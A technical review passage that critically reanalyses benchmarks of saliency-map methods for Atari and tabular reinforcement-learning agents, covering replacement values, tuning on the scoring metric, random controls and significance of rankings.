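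With random noise, all seven variants have a negative average q-value score in both Breakout and Space Invaders. The true future reward can't be below zero, because the reward is the gain in the game's score, which never falls in these games. Huber and colleagues explain that some agents give strongly negative values to a fully covered screen. Those two rankings therefore depend heavily on frames for which the agent predicts an impossible future reward.

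Huber and colleagues chose to divide q-values but not advantages because this treatment had the lowest standard deviation in the test on 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity. The variants had patches of 4 to 10 pixels, in black or grey, with or without a softmax on the q-values. They calculated each standard deviation over 2,000 scores, 1,000 for each replacement value, so it rises when black and noise give different average scores, as well as when scores differ between states. Choosing the lowest standard deviation therefore favours a treatment that gives similar scores for black and noise, although the difference between them was one of the main findings.

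### Tuning on the metric that ranks the methods

Each method has settings, such as the size of the patch it hides, and researchers often adjust them until the maps look sensible. Huber and colleagues rightly object that such maps may look convincing without matching what the agent uses. They tuned the methods on the insertion metric instead, testing 4,918 combinations of settings. For each combination, they averaged the scores for black and noise, standardized the results for the q-value and the advantage, and added the two. They used the highest-scoring combination that took no more than three seconds per map.

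| Method | Best setting without a time limit | Best setting within three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1-pixel black patch: 6.76 (10.9 s) | 2-pixel black patch: 2.33 (2.8 s) |
| Noise Sensitivity | Radius of 2: 3.08 (5.8 s) | Radius of 3: 0.94 (2.6 s) |
| SARFA | Black circle, radius of 1: 7.03 (12.1 s) | Black circle, radius of 2: 1.46 (3.0 s) |
| RISE | 3,000 masks: 3.21 (5.1 s) | 1,000 masks: 2.66 (1.5 s) |
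| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 3,000 samples: 4.35 (10.7 s) | 1,000 samples: 2.55 (1.7 s) |
| LIME, Quickshift | 3,000 samples: 6.24 (11.4 s) | 1,500 samples: 4.23 (2.8 s) |
| LIME, SLIC | 3,000 samples: 3.99 (3.1 s) | 2,000 samples: 3.86 (2.1 s) |

These tuning scores can't be used to rank the methods against each other, because they were evidently standardized separately for each method. The scores for Noise Sensitivity's ten settings, for example, add up to exactly zero. Scores within a row can still be compared, and they show that the time limit affected some methods much more than others. It ruled out one-pixel patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA, even though those patches scored far better than the ones used, but it barely lowered the score for LIME with SLIC. Which settings meet the limit also depends on the hardware, an Nvidia GTX Titan X, so a faster graphics card could change the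 final ranking.

The search was also uneven across methods. Noise Sensitivity had 10 settings, SARFA had 20 and Occlusion Sensitivity had 40, while RISE and LIME had 4,848 between them. A method with thousands of settings is more likely to have one that suits the test states by chance.

Huber and colleagues used only ten test states because RISE and LIME were too slow to tune on all 1,000. They tried 22 sets of ten states. Ten of the sets were random, and 12 came from variants of an algorithm that picks important states that differ from one another. They kept the set that best reproduced the ranking of the 28 Occlusion Sensitivity variants on the full 1,000 Pac-Man states, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the q-value. Those correlations are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 22 candidates. The check also didn't cover the other methods, or even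 the two-pixel patch eventually used for Occlusion Sensitivity, since the smallest patch in the check was four pixels.

The results for SARFA suggest that ten states were too few for tuning. On those states, black circles with a radius of 2 scored 1.46 and blurred circles of the same size scored 0.55. Huber and colleagues later ran the blurred version on all 1,000 Pac-Man states, with the other settings unchanged. Averaged over black and noise, it scored higher than the black version on the advantage (0.68 to 0.48) and marginally higher on the q-value (0.81 to 0.80). Tuning on ten states had therefore ranked the two versions in the wrong order by its own criterion. However, the blurred version took 6.1 seconds per map, so the time limit would have ruled it out anyway.

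### Black patches win under black, grey patches under noise

The next table gives the Pac-Man q-value scores of the seven variants, with their ranks in brackets.

| Variant | Random noise | Black | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 0.54 (6) | 3.08 (1) | 25 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.75 (3) | 0.66 (7) | 16 |
| SARFA | 0.76 (2) | 0.83 (6) | 16 |
| RISE | 1.10 (1) | 1.01 (5) | 16 |
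| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 0.46 (7) | 2.83 (2) | 25 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 0.67 (4) | 2.49 (3) | 1 |
| LIME, SLIC | 0.62 (5) | 2.47 (4) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 100, so the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is

1 − 6 × 100 / (7 × 48) = −0.79

The agent, the states and the maps are the same in both columns. Only the replacement value in the metric differs. The same calculation for the other games and for the advantage gives these results, leaving out the control:

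| Game and output | Best with black | Best with random noise | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity | RISE | −0.79 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | SARFA | RISE | −0.93 |
| Breakout, q-value | LIME, Felzenszwalb | LIME, Quickshift | 0.57 |
| Breakout, advantage | LIME, SLIC | RISE | 0.31 |
| Frostbite, q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity | RISE | −0.68 |
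| Frostbite, advantage | SARFA | Noise Sensitivity | −0.61 |
| Space Invaders, q-value | LIME, SLIC | RISE | −0.71 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | SARFA | LIME, Felzenszwalb and SLIC (tied) | 0.33 |

Five of the eight correlations are strongly negative, and no variant ranks first under both replacements in any row. Each correlation is rough because it is computed from seven entries, three of which are versions of LIME.

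Huber and colleagues had noticed during tuning that the colour a method uses to make its maps affects its score. They therefore ran Occlusion Sensitivity again with grey patches, and SARFA with blurred circles, keeping the other settings. The Pac-Man scores were:

| Version | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
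| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random-map control | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the patches from black to grey moves Occlusion Sensitivity down from first place to last on the q-value with black replacement, but up from sixth to first with noise replacement. The same change lowers SARFA's score on the advantage from 1.70 to 0.23 with black replacement and raises it from −0.74 to 1.12 with noise.

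The earlier linear model, in which replacing a pixel x with r lowers the output by w(x − r), can explain the near-symmetry in the first two rows. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so on average it lowers the output by w(x − 0.5), the same amount as mid-grey. A map made with grey patches therefore measures, one patch at a time, the effect that the noise version of the metric produces, and a map made with black patches does the same for the black version. A DQN isn't linear, but the scores fit this account well. They show that a method does well when its maps and the metric hide pixels in similar ways.

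A match between the colour a method uses to hide pixels and the colour used in the test doesn't explain every result. RISE and LIME also hide pixels by setting them to zero (black), yet RISE leads the q-value ranking in three games when the test uses noise. Blur isn't the neutral option its supporters hoped for either. Huber and colleagues were surprised to find that saliency maps made with blur behaved much like those made with grey, doing best when tested with noise and poorly with black.

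Averaging the two replacements doesn't solve the problem either. On the Pac-Man q-value, Occlusion Sensitivity averages 1.81 with black patches and 1.65 with grey ones. Only one of these versions could be used in the main results because the tuning procedure allowed one setting per method. With grey patches, Occlusion Sensitivity would have ranked last instead of first.

### Where random maps do better

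The control is a map of uniform random numbers. It beats a real method in only two of 56 comparisons with black replacement (SARFA on the Breakout q-value and Occlusion Sensitivity on the Breakout advantage), but in 35 of 56 with random noise. With random noise, it ranks first of the eight entries on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, and second to RISE on the q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

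The random maps' leads in Frostbite and Space Invaders are too small, relative to the spread of scores, to show that they are better than real maps. In Frostbite, the random-map control scores 0.40 and the next entry, Noise Sensitivity, scores 0.38, each with a standard deviation of 1.2. In Space Invaders, all eight scores lie between 0.66 and 0.89, with standard deviations of 2.8 to 4.3. Even if all 1,000 states were independent, we couldn't distinguish the best real method from random maps in either game. The noise version of the metric, applied to the advantage, gives no basis for preferring any of the original seven variants in these two games.

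The extra runs show that the metric can still distinguish a suitable method from the control under noise. Blurred SARFA scores 1.12 on the Pac-Man advantage against −0.22 for the control, a very large margin. In Frostbite it scores 0.73 against 0.40, and in Space Invaders 1.02 against 0.89, which is again too close to call. The original variants therefore failed in Pac-Man at least partly because of their settings. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the noise may hide too much of what decides the agent's move.

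RISE beats the control in 14 of the 16 rankings, more often than any other variant. Noise Sensitivity and two of the LIME versions each beat it in 11, and SARFA, tuned to black, in only eight. This agrees with the authors' remark that RISE comes closest to working across all versions of the metric, though some of its wins are very small. In Frostbite, for example, it leads the control by 0.92 to 0.88 on the q-value with noise.

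### How large the margins are

Huber and colleagues report means and standard deviations but no significance tests. Their figures allow a rough check. If two entries have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n independent states, the difference in standard errors is

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

On the Pac-Man q-value with noise, RISE scores 1.10 ± 2.0 and the control scores 0.85 ± 1.5. The combined standard deviation is √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so with 1,000 independent states the standard error of the difference is 0.079, and RISE's lead of 0.25 is 3.2 standard errors. But neighbouring states resemble each other, so the effective number of independent states may be smaller. If it is 100, the standard error is 0.25 and the lead is only 1.0 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

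| Comparison | Lead | Standard errors, n = 1,000 | Standard errors, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, q-value, noise: RISE over control | 0.25 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Pac-Man, q-value, black: Occlusion Sensitivity over control | 2.55 | 24.4 | 7.7 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, black: SARFA over Occlusion Sensitivity | 0.47 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black: SARFA over Occlusion Sensitivity | 0.63 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
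| Space Invaders, advantage, black: SARFA over LIME, SLIC | 0.30 | 21.2 | 6.7 |
| Breakout, advantage, black: LIME, SLIC over SARFA | 0.18 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Either way, Occlusion Sensitivity still leads the control in Pac-Man (3.08 ± 3.2 against 0.53 ± 0.8), and SARFA keeps its three first places on the advantage. SARFA's second place in Breakout might be a tie for first.

The figure of 100 is an illustration. The formula for correlated frames gives roughly that number when the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.82, but nobody has published that correlation for these scores. The formula for z also treats the two sets of scores as uncorrelated, although both come from the same states. If the two methods tend to do well on the same states, the true standard error is smaller. With 100 independent states, RISE's lead over the control would reach two standard errors if the correlation between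 their scores were about 0.78. Anyone with the scores for each state can settle this by calculating the difference state by state and resampling whole episodes.

### One trained agent per game

The benchmark has only one agent per game, so it doesn't measure variation between agents, and the standard errors above don't include it. *Let's Play Again* (2019) notes that reinforcement-learning researchers often train several agents from different random seeds to account for this variation.

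Testing the methods on a different agent could have only a small effect on their ranking. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, and within each Atari game, agents trained with the same algorithm divided their saliency among the objects in much the same way. But training settings can have a large effect on saliency. When they increased the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience that a DQN learns from, the share of saliency on the bricks in Breakout rose from about 25% to about 60%. Agents with smaller buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. A method that marks small moving objects well could therefore rank higher on one DQN agent than on another.

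A benchmark with a single agent per game can't show whether that agent is typical. Even agents that differ only in their random seed can include rare exceptions. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 512 such maze agents, and only one combined high ability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

### Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA with the colour held fixed

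A comparison between Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA avoids the problem of matching colours, since both made their original maps by painting small areas black. One used squares two pixels wide and the other circles with a radius of two pixels, so the main difference left is the formula that turns a change in the q-values into a score. These are the results with black replacement:

| Game | Occlusion Sensitivity, q-value | SARFA, q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity, advantage | SARFA, advantage |
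|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Occlusion Sensitivity ranks first on the q-value in all four games, and SARFA ranks first on the advantage in all four. With 100 independent states, the smallest of the eight margins is about 2.6 standard errors. With 50, it would be 1.8, but eight results in the expected directions would still be hard to attribute to chance.

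SARFA's rank also differs between the q-value and the advantage. On the q-value with black replacement, it comes sixth in three games and seventh in Breakout. On the advantage, it comes first in those three games and second in Breakout. In Pac-Man, SARFA accounts for most of the disagreement between the q-value and advantage rankings, which have a correlation of 0.36 with SARFA and 0.83 without it.

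This is expected from the two formulas, since only SARFA compares the chosen action with the others. The maps are also consistent with it. Huber and colleagues found that no SARFA map for Pac-Man marked the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did.

The condition is that black must be a sensible way to hide the features of interest. With random noise as the replacement, the black versions of both methods mostly do no better than random maps, though the extra runs suggest that SARFA's formula still has some advantage in that case. Blurred SARFA has a higher advantage score than Noise Sensitivity, which also blurs circles, although with a radius of three pixels instead of two, in all four games with both replacements. With noise, however, it scores higher than grey Occlusion Sensitivity only in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

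With black replacement, blurred SARFA drops to fifth of the seven on the advantage in Pac-Man and Breakout, and to second in Frostbite. It would still come first in Space Invaders, with 0.44 against 0.29 for the next best. Blurred SARFA beats the control in all eight cases, so Huber and colleagues understate its performance when they describe the black-replacement scores of both extra versions as similar to random maps. Their description is right for grey Occlusion Sensitivity.

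None of this shows that SARFA's maps are correct. Scoring by the advantage favors SARFA because it was built to find features that affect the agent's preference for its move. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that there is still no independent ground truth for checking saliency maps of Atari agents.

### Which maps depend on what the agent learned

The parameter-randomization check provides separate evidence. Huber and colleagues ran it on 1,000 states per game, working down from the output layer. They compared the new maps with the original ones using Spearman rank correlation, structural similarity (SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness), and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs, which record the direction of edges). They counted a map as unchanged if only its sign switched. To test these measures, they also compared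 pairs of random maps and got average similarities below 0.04.

Most of the methods passed the check, with results about as good as those of the best gradient methods in the check's original study. Noise Sensitivity was an exception because its maps changed relatively little when only the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the network's internal features into a q-value for each action.

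To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made little difference. The original formula sums the squared changes over all actions. Replacing it with the formula from Occlusion Sensitivity, which uses only the chosen action, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They take this as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection to the original formula.

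A short calculation supports them. The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer h by a matrix of weights W, so if hiding a region changes h by Δh, Noise Sensitivity gives it the score

S = ½ ‖W Δh‖²

If the output layer's weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and the agent has m actions, the average value of S is ½mσ²‖Δh‖². A map made with a random output layer therefore largely shows how much perturbing each region changes the hidden layer. This map can look much like the original even though the random weights contain no information about which action is better.

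However, the new formula both uses one action instead of all of them and keeps the sign of the change instead of squaring it, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement. Squaring the change for a single random action would, on average, still give a score proportional to ‖Δh‖², but with more scatter. Testing a version that squares the change for the chosen action alone would separate the two effects.

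Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) identify problems with the check itself in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that SSIM and rank correlation are low for any two noisy maps, so noisy methods look more dependent on the weights than they are. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, averaging out the noise narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also note that randomizing only the output layer leaves the lower layers trained, so even a faithful map may not change much at that stage.

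Both problems make a direct comparison between Noise Sensitivity and Occlusion Sensitivity less certain. At this setting, Noise Sensitivity scores only every third pixel and fills in the rest smoothly, so its maps contain less noise. But the repaired version uses the same circles and smoothing, and if the trained lower layers limited how far any map could change, they would have limited the repaired version's maps too. The formula therefore remains the best explanation for Noise Sensitivity's result.

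LIME passed on rank correlation and SSIM but failed on the HOG measure, which showed that its maps before and after randomization were very similar. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels. LIME divides the screen into superpixels using only the image, and gives every pixel within a superpixel the same score. The scores depend on the agent, but the boundaries, which HOGs respond to, stay the same whatever the network has learned. A neat outline around a ghost is therefore not evidence that the agent recognizes its shape.

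### No method for every case

Huber and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every situation, and that none of the five can show in general which part of the input was most relevant to the agent's decision. Each shows something narrower, which depends on the output it measures and how it hides pixels. In Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black circles can show which objects' presence affected the agent's choice of move, while Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches can show which objects' presence affected the agent's estimate of its prospects. Huber and colleagues regard the difference between the two outputs as a property of the agents, and the dependence on the value that replaces hidden pixels as a flaw in current methods.

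The scores support that conclusion better than they support some of the paper's specific advice. The paper recommends SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and the scores with black replacement support this. For the state value, it recommends Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE, but with black replacement Occlusion Sensitivity has the best q-value score in only two games, and a version of LIME has the best in the other two. In Breakout, all three versions of LIME do much better than Occlusion Sensitivity (5.80 to 7.48, against 3.16), although the standard deviations are very large. RISE never ranks above fourth with black replacement, so the case for it depends on the noise version of the metric, where it has only a small lead over random maps in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

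They advise choosing the question first and then searching for settings that suit it. If the question is about removing objects from a dark screen, that means tuning and scoring with black alone instead of averaging over black and noise. Tuning on one set of episodes and scoring on another would also keep chance features of ten states from determining the outcome.

Huber and colleagues expect two of their findings to hold for agents that receive lists of numbers instead of images, as long as the agents choose from a fixed set of actions. The first is that explaining the q-value differs from explaining the choice of action, and the second is that Noise Sensitivity's formula has a weakness. Their expectation is reasonable because neither finding depends on how a method hides pixels, but the benchmark includes no such agents.

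## What XRL-Bench and comparisons in method papers support

XRL-Bench covers both agents that receive lists of numbers and agents that receive screen images. Its four faithfulness metrics often rank the same methods in very different orders, and the lead of its authors' own method depends on the metric. Papers that introduce a new saliency method also publish rankings, and the new method usually comes first. In some cases, the authors trained the new method on almost the same operation they later used to score it.

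### Four metrics and two ways to disturb a feature

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares saliency methods on six games, with one trained agent per game. The state is tabular, meaning a list of numbers, in four of the games: Cart Pole (4 numbers), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty (520), a commercial basketball game from NetEase, where the authors work. The state is an image in the other two, Breakout and Pong.

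The image comparison covers Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which combines ideas from the first two), Noise Sensitivity and SARFA. The tabular comparison adds LIME and the authors' own method, TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to copy the agent's actions and then computes SHAP values for the trees.

| Metric | What it does | What it records | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
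| AIM | Sets the most important features to zero | How often the agent keeps its action | Low |
| AUM | Sets the least important features to zero | How often the agent keeps its action | High |
| PGI | Adds a little random noise to the most important features | Size of the change in the output for the chosen action | High |
| PGU | Adds a little random noise to the least important features | Size of the change in the output for the chosen action | Low |

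Each score is the area under a curve as the number of disturbed features, K, grows.

Setting features to zero can favour different features than adding noise does. In the earlier linear model, the effect of setting a feature to zero depends on its weight and its current value, while the effect of adding noise depends only on the weight.

The two pairs of metrics also measure different outputs. For a DQN, PGI and PGU track the q-value of the chosen action, so they change when the q-values of all actions shift equally. AIM and AUM don't change in that case, because the agent still chooses the same action. Xiong and colleagues partly blame the focus on the chosen action for the poor scores of SARFA and Noise Sensitivity, which take all actions into account. This explanation fits Noise Sensitivity better than SARFA, whose score starts from the probability of the chosen action. It also doesn't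 explain the results on Dunk City Dynasty, where SARFA ranks second on PGI but sixth on AIM.

### Rankings recomputed from the published scores

For images, Xiong and colleagues conclude from both pairs of metrics that gradient-based methods are more faithful than perturbation-based ones. The table gives the Pong scores on AIM and PGI, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | AIM | PGI | Squared difference in rank |
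|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 0.111 (1) | 2.271 (4) | 9 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.114 (2) | 2.453 (1) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.128 (3) | 2.213 (5) | 4 |
| SARFA | 0.147 (4) | 2.375 (2) | 4 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.148 (5) | 2.346 (3) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × 22 / (5 × 24) = −0.1

AIM supports the authors' conclusion, but PGI puts both perturbation methods above two of the three gradient methods. The same calculation for the other games gives these correlations:

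| Game | AIM and AUM | PGI and PGU | AIM and PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Cart Pole | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Flappy Bird | −0.05 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | −0.60 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Pong | 0.60 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

These figures are rough, because the correlation between two random rankings of five methods has a standard deviation of 0.5. Still, metrics that disturb features in the same way usually agree with each other more than AIM and PGI do.

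In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP ranks first on AIM and AUM, fifth on PGU and sixth of seven on PGI. It causes most of the disagreement between the metrics in that environment. Without it, the correlation between AIM and PGI rises from 0.21 to 0.71.

Three of the four metrics largely agree in Breakout. AUM, PGI and PGU all rank the three gradient methods in the top three places, Noise Sensitivity fourth and SARFA last, with a wide gap between the gradient methods and the other two. On PGU, the gradient methods score 0.35 to 0.38, while Noise Sensitivity scores 0.62 and SARFA 0.99. Only AIM differs, ranking SARFA second and Noise Sensitivity third. In Pong the exception is PGI, so dropping the same metric in every game would not remove the disagreement.

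Contrary to the general preference for gradient methods, LIME, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity all rank above the three gradient methods on AUM, PGI and PGU in Dunk City Dynasty. One possible reason is that some of the 520 input numbers are categories, such as a player's ID. A slightly larger ID means a different player, so a gradient with respect to it has no clear meaning. Adding noise to an ID or replacing it with zero has no clear meaning either, so the metrics may be no better suited to these inputs than the gradient methods are.

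### A random control from the same tables

Xiong and colleagues report no random-map control, but their scores can substitute for one. If a map ranks the features at random, its K most important and K least important features are both random sets of K, so AIM and AUM have the same expected value, as do PGI and PGU. A useful map should therefore have a higher AUM than AIM and a higher PGI than PGU.

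Of the 38 combinations of game and method, ten fail the comparison of AIM with AUM: two in Lunar Lander, two in Cart Pole and six of the seven in Flappy Bird. Seven fail the comparison of PGI with PGU. The benchmark gives no standard errors, so the narrower failures may be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues attribute the problem in Flappy Bird to the agent doing nothing roughly ten times as often as it flaps.

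In Lunar Lander, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity fail both comparisons and take the last two places on all four metrics. This is the benchmark's clearest result, but it may reflect the implementation more than the formulas. For example, Xiong and colleagues describe Noise Sensitivity as blurring its inputs, and it is hard to see what blurring means for a list that mixes positions, speeds and angles.

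TabularSHAP passes one comparison in Cart Pole by a large margin (an AIM of 0.134 and an AUM of 0.960) and fails the other (a PGI of 0.452 and a PGU of 0.522). This may be because zero is a meaningful value in Cart Pole, where the four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Setting the angle to zero makes the pole appear upright to the agent instead of hiding the angle. TabularSHAP seems good at finding the features that change the action when set to zero, but poor at finding those to which the q-value is most sensitive.

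Another problem is that the Pong agent keeps its action only 15% to 17% of the time, averaged over the curve, even when the least important pixels are set to zero first. Picking one of the six actions at random would match the original action about as often, so zeroing pixels seems to disrupt this agent almost immediately. The six actions also include the same paddle moves with and without the fire button, so a changed action isn't always a changed move. Many of the differences between methods are also tiny. SARFA and Noise Sensitivity differ by only 0.001 on AIM, while the standard error for an average of 0.15 could be as large as 0.006 even with 4,000 independent states.

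### Keeping the better of two results

Some methods give some features negative scores, and Xiong and colleagues reasonably point out that a strongly negative feature may matter a great deal. They therefore defined the top K features both by signed score and by absolute score, calculated every metric each way, and kept the better result.

This gives some methods two attempts and others one. SARFA and Noise Sensitivity produce only positive scores, so both definitions give them the same order. For the other methods, if the two orders were equally good and their results differed only by independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the better result would still be 0.56σ too favourable on average. The advantage can be much larger when the orders differ in quality.

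A method's scores in one row may also be based on different feature orders. Noise changes the output most when it is added to the features with the largest effects in either direction, so PGI may favour the absolute order. Removing the features that support an action is a better way to change it, so AIM may favour the signed order. A user has to pick one order before reading the map and can't get the better score on both metrics. Publishing the results for both orders would solve the problem.

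### What TabularSHAP's lead means

TabularSHAP does well on AIM and AUM, ranking first on AIM in all four tabular games and on AUM in three. It has an advantage on these metrics because its trees are trained to predict the agent's action, and AIM and AUM measure whether that action changes. PGI and PGU measure the output behind the action, which the trees are not trained on. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces. That argument would also weaken their evidence from PGI and PGU for gradient methods, and it would apply to AIM and AUM as well, since setting features to zero is a perturbation.

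Explaining a copy of the agent can also mislead because the copy may choose the same actions using different features. In the earlier example with two road junctions, the vehicle follows the arrow on each sign, but a tree could copy every turn by looking only at the distance. SHAP values for the tree would then assign all the importance to the distance instead of the arrow. *ReShap* (2026) also explains agents through simpler copies, and scores a copy by the share of states in which it picks the agent's action. The tree would get a perfect score on this test despite using the wrong feature, because it always makes the same turn as the vehicle.

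Xiong and colleagues also used TabularSHAP on bots in a NetEase fighting game. The bots attacked twice before using a skill that should have followed the first attack. The SHAP values pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable, and engineers traced this to a bug that failed to register that the bot was on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the right sequence. The repair confirms this explanation in a way that a faithfulness score can't. But Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with other methods on this case, so other methods might have found the same input.

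### VisionMask learns the test

VisionMask is a neural network that Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained to produce saliency maps for a fixed agent. They published a revised version in 2025. For each action, the network outputs a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask is laid over the frame s using a replacement value r:

s′ = s × m + r × (1 − m)

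Pixels with a mask value of 1 stay visible, and pixels with a value of 0 take the replacement value, usually the game's background colour. During training, the agent receives the masked frame s′ and a reversed version that hides the important pixels and shows the rest. The training objective rewards masks that make the agent choose its original action on s′ and become undecided among all its actions on the reversed frame. It also limits the mask's area, because otherwise a mask that showed the whole screen would score very well.

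Zuo and colleagues use the same formula to measure insertion. They start with a mask of zeros, switch pixels to 1 in order of importance, and record the probability of the chosen action. For deletion, they start with ones and switch pixels to 0. Their third faithfulness metric, accuracy, is the share of masked frames on which the agent still chooses the same action.

| Training objective | Matching metric | Remaining difference |
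|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its action on the masked frame | Accuracy | Accuracy counts only whether the action is the same |
| The agent keeps its action on the masked frame | Insertion | The metric uses masks of zeros and ones, and many sizes of mask |
| The agent is undecided without the important pixels | Deletion | The metric follows only the chosen action |

Huber and colleagues tuned a few settings on their insertion metric. VisionMask is tuned much more heavily, because training adjusts all the weights of a large network to do well on an objective very close to the test. The perturbation methods in the comparison use fixed formulas that are not adjusted this way, so VisionMask should outperform them unless its training fails.

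It wins 17 of 18 comparisons on the three metrics. The table gives its insertion and deletion scores in percent, alongside the best score among the five other methods. Explainer is another learned method, originally designed for image classifiers.

| Game | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 67.6 | 49.0 (Explainer) | 20.4 | 18.9 (RISE) |
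| Enduro | 41.2 | 39.1 (RISE) | 32.9 | 33.3 (SARFA) |
| Seaquest | 34.3 | 30.0 (Explainer) | 6.4 | 7.6 (SARFA) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 62.8 | 59.2 (Explainer) | 17.0 | 18.8 (SARFA) |
| VizDoom | 18.1 | 17.6 (Explainer) | 14.2 | 14.4 (Explainer) |
| Highway | 25.8 | 25.6 (SARFA) | 19.8 | 20.0 (LIME and RISE) |

The margins between methods vary a lot, and the results table has no standard errors. In Highway, a driving simulation, the methods barely differ. The agent has five actions, so with no preference it would give each a probability of 20%, and every deletion score lies between 19.8% and 20.9%. Highway and the 3D shooter VizDoom both use DQN agents. If the probabilities come from a softmax over q-values that are close together, they will stay nearly equal whatever the saliency map shows.

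Among the five other methods, the deletion and insertion rankings have a correlation of 0.9 in Super Mario Bros but −0.7 in Enduro. VisionMask still leads on both metrics in Enduro. This is an achievement, though also what one would expect, because its objective rewards both preserving the action and changing it.

### What the win shows

VisionMask's scores come from frames that Zuo and colleagues kept out of training, so the scores reflect more than memorization. If the frames were split at random instead of by episode, though, many test frames would still have near-identical neighbours in the training set. In Seaquest, the agent chooses the same action on 99.6% of the masked frames as on the originals. VisionMask is the right tool for finding a region that is enough to produce the agent's action on a background-coloured screen, and its training for that task is an advantage.

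The scores do not show that the agent relies on the same region when it sees the full frame. Suppose an agent jumps whenever it sees a narrow green column, and the screen contains a green pipe and a wide green hill. A mask could make the agent jump by uncovering a narrow strip of the hill, even though the agent was responding to the pipe on the full frame. VisionMask's training discourages this, because the pipe would remain on the reversed frame and the agent would still jump. But the objective only weighs such penalties against each other, and it checks only the agent's outputs on masked frames.

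*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests this gap directly by optimizing the insertion curve and then examining the hidden computation behind the score. Neither insertion nor deletion constrains that computation, so a network can produce the same output from a masked image through different internal computations.

Accuracy is an even weaker basis for ranking the methods because it depends on the scale of the map. Halving every value in a map doesn't change its insertion score, since the pixels stay in the same order. But the replacement value then makes up at least half of every pixel in the masked frame, which may confuse the agent. This could explain why Noise Sensitivity and SARFA both have an accuracy of only 16.9% in Super Mario Bros, close to the 14.3% expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. A map of ones would score 100%, which is the same loophole that Fake-CAM exploits.

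The choice of replacement value is also part of the comparison. Zuo and colleagues tested four on Super Mario Bros:

| Metric | Background | Black | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 67.5 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 20.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 25.0 |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 97.8 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

They chose the background colour for its balance across the metrics. It has the best insertion score, but black has the best deletion score. The background colour is a sensible choice for a game because it removes objects without adding new ones. However, the formula for the metrics also contains the replacement r, and the paper doesn't specify whether r changed there too. If it did, the four versions were scored on different tests; otherwise, three of them were tested with a replacement they had not been trained with.

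The paper's other tests suggest that retraining can also matter. Zuo and colleagues prefer a maximum mask area of 0.1. In their comparison of areas, that version scores 57.0 on insertion, about ten points below the main result for the same game. They do not explain the gap, which is larger than VisionMask's insertion lead in any of the other five games.

A fairer comparison would let the other methods use the background colour when they make their maps. Noise Sensitivity, for example, blurs the frame instead. In the Atari benchmark, changing only the colour moved Occlusion Sensitivity from last place to first. A fairer comparison would also score every method with a replacement that none of them used.

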